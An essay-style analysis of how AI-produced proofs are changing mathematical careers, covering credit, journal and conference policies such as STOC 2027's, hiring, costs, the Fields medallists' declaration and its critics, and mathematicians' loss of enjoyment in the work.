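Hiring committees can't observe how a candidate thinks over five years, so they look at what the candidate has published. The anthropologist Ochigame's *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) describes the usual rule for theorems as first past the finish line, meaning that whoever publishes the final step gets most of the credit, however much the proof owes to earlier work. The rule was unfair to the people who had done that work, but the person who got the credit at least had to be able to prove hard theorems.

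OpenAI's paper on fluid equations shows how badly credit can now be assigned. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa contributed key ideas to the solution, yet much of the news coverage didn't mention them. By his account, OpenAI, which completed the solution, had also spent millions of dollars on computing with models that nobody outside the company could use.

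Baker sits on several journals' editorial boards and sees a consensus forming that editors should judge the mathematics and ignore how much AI contributed. He agrees, but points out that someone else must then judge the author. Suppose two job candidates have each published a good theorem in the same journal. One spent two years on the theorem, and the other got theirs from a model over a weekend. The journal was right to accept both papers, but a hiring committee can learn almost nothing from them about which candidate to choose.

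Journals also receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, told Scientific American that AI can be very helpful, but that this benefit looks small next to the "huge mess around it". *Hostages* expresses doubt that anyone can still build a career on refereed papers.

Theoretical computer scientists have gone furthest in changing the rules for submitting papers. STOC is one of the leading conferences in their field, where a conference paper can count for as much as a journal article does in mathematics. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make all submissions public with the authors' names, and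 require a video for each in which an author explains the work. The rules also allow both authors and reviewers to use AI.

The five-paper limit and the video requirement didn't keep submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 in earlier years. A limit of five is generous, since few theorists used to finish five good papers in a year, and the committee can't know how many people would have sent ten. The video rule is more interesting because it requires authors to show that they understand their work, but the evidence it provides is weak. An author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question.

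A group of theory faculty has proposed a stricter limit for hiring, which Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would gain nothing by producing twenty papers. The cutoff in effect treats work from before July as better evidence, which helps people who already had a publication list. Someone with ten older papers could show thirteen works, while a student who started this autumn could never show more than three.

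Etingof and Gerovitch would rely mainly on talks, interviews and long conversations to judge mathematicians, and would value a theorem equally whether or not AI helped to prove it. A good mathematician can probably tell within an hour whether somebody understands a proof. But if 300 people apply for a post, an hour with each would take 300 hours, while a committee can skim their publication lists in a couple of days. The committee therefore needs some evidence for cutting the list to perhaps ten people before it interviews anyone. If papers no longer provide that evidence, the most likely substitutes are recommendation letters and the adviser's name, and both favor people with good connections.

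A mathematician who mentions an unfinished idea now risks having a colleague give it to a model and publish first. Some respondents to the MIT survey said they had stopped publicizing work in progress for this reason. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. Mathematicians depend on seminars and conversations to spread ideas, so secrecy could slow their work even with faster tools.

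Money also matters more now. In 2023 Ochigame worried that computing power would become an advantage in finding theorems, favoring rich institutions. DeepTech reports that over 60% of the survey's respondents who use AI in research pay for it themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on a subscription. That is $2,400 a year, or 6% of a $40,000 stipend.

Ochigame predicted in the same essay that if machines searched for proofs, people would increasingly have to interpret and explain the results. Kun and Thom have done so, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped write a version of the unit distance proof for human readers. But Ochigame couldn't say whether anyone would properly value this work once someone else had the credit for the theorem. Mathematicians also had no consistent way to reward formal proofs of known theorems. Until committees hire people for explaining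 results, a young mathematician takes a considerable risk by specializing in that work.

### Petitions and refusals

On 11 September, a week after OpenAI's result on fluid equations, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao, one of the 25, invited others to sign. Almost 5,000 people had signed two days later, and more than 7,200 by 16 September.

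The medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems. They object that AI companies use as benchmarks the problems mathematicians use to find new ideas. Hurried announcements of solutions leave no time to extract the ideas or credit earlier work, and the medallists fear that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground". A Chinese account, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), also reports their concern for training. Mathematicians set problems so that students develop the abilities they need for research, and the medallists consider students and ideas the profession's most precious resources.

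Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two very different objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the declaration "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested, and that a machine-checked result extends their toolkit in the same way. He adds that measuring longitude once took great skill and earned large prizes, and that nobody mourns it now that satellites do the job. The comparison works less well for mathematicians who wanted the understanding that came with the answer, the group the medallists wrote for, than for people who needed to know where their ship was.

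M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but was still "completely dissatisfied". He finds it naive to complain that corporations have commercial aims. Mathematicians told young people to publish or perish, and departments counted papers, so he thinks it strange to blame machines for producing the output that universities chose to reward. Twenty-five Fields medallists could have used their authority to change that system. His criticism is more useful to early-career mathematicians than the medallists', because their departments could act on it without any company's consent.

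Max Weinreich has called for mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, he argues that AI tools bypass understanding and devalue mathematical knowledge, that mathematicians don't need them, and that people will soon not want their names associated with AI. He proposes that departments, journals and institutions act together. Boaz Barak, on Windows on Theory, places this view at one extreme of the responses to AI and thinks mathematicians can use AI for many things besides solving open problems. Tasmin Chu, who shares Weinreich's opposition, concedes in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that a future for mathematics without AI is unlikely to succeed.

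The MIT survey helps explain why a collective refusal to use AI is unlikely. Among respondents who had a view on using AI in research, 55% disliked it, yet many of them keep using it because they fear falling behind. If everybody stopped together, nobody would lose ground to a colleague. But a student who stops alone has fewer papers when applying for jobs, and companies would still go on proving theorems. Refusal could therefore work only if journals and hiring committees enforced it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* accepts Tasmin Chu's argument that mathematicians have real power over refereeing, hiring and whether machine mathematics gets separate journals. It rejects her refusal to negotiate with the companies.

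In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of Britain's Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking him to declare an AI "emergency". They were worried about humanity as well as mathematics, and another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter. It led to a meeting on 29 October, where about 300 people filled the society's rooms in London and 700 more took part online. Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford, who convened the meeting, wanted a "constructive" way forward. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind.

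### The pleasure of the work

Harris's essay begins by quoting two Belgian prize-winners. Stefaan Vaes told the queen of Belgium that mathematicians choose their profession "because we like it", and Pierre Deligne said he had discovered that one could earn a living by playing. Harris calls this unalienated labor. In Marx's sense, labor is alienated when its product and purpose belong to somebody else, whereas a mathematician chooses a problem out of curiosity and gives the result away for anyone to use. Harris considers the Handshake offer a textbook case of alienated labor because the firm owned the results and decided what they were for, even though it paid 100 to 200 times what the least credentialed workers get for labeling data.

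By this standard, a well-paid mathematician who corrects a company's model all day still has a job but no longer has the reason for wanting it. Harris sees the Leiden Declaration, which he helped to write, as a sign that mathematicians still have a choice. He points to projects that use AI with public money or on a single laptop, without a commercial product.

Avigad finds that the mathematicians he talks to worry less about losing their jobs than about what doing mathematics will feel like. Most were drawn to it because they enjoy thinking. They remember getting lost in problems in graduate school, and they now look for the same feeling in the shower or in a queue for coffee. Avigad himself finds it "hard to find the motivation to struggle" when ChatGPT can answer in seconds. In the MIT survey, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. Eighty-six respondents said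 they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be very happy.

Some mathematicians describe this as grief. After a run of AI counterexamples in the summer, Kirwin Hampshire wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis" in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who feels part of a conversation with everybody who did mathematics before her. She doesn't expect to feel that about machine proofs, much as she wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs by her favorite band. She also thinks graduate students need time to struggle and that AI is "burning the ladders" for them.

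Mathematicians have mixed feelings about AI. Many of the more than 20 whom Understanding AI spoke to at the congress in Philadelphia this summer were optimistic. Baker calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and uses it to understand ideas that interest him, but he also feels angry and in mourning. A professor with a permanent post can use AI for the tedious parts of the work and keep the interesting ones, but a doctoral student may have to use it for the interesting parts as well, because other applicants will. *Navigating the AI crisis* similarly complains that distinguished mathematicians near retirement find it easy to imagine a world without the profession.

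Enjoyment also affects how many people want the job. Many mathematicians could earn more in finance or technology, and some accept an academic salary because they like the work. If they come to like it less, universities will have to pay more or lose some of the best students, even if the number of posts stays the same. Accounting lost students when finance began to pay much better, but mathematics could lose them because the work got worse. Higher pay would not help much to keep people who came to prove things themselves.
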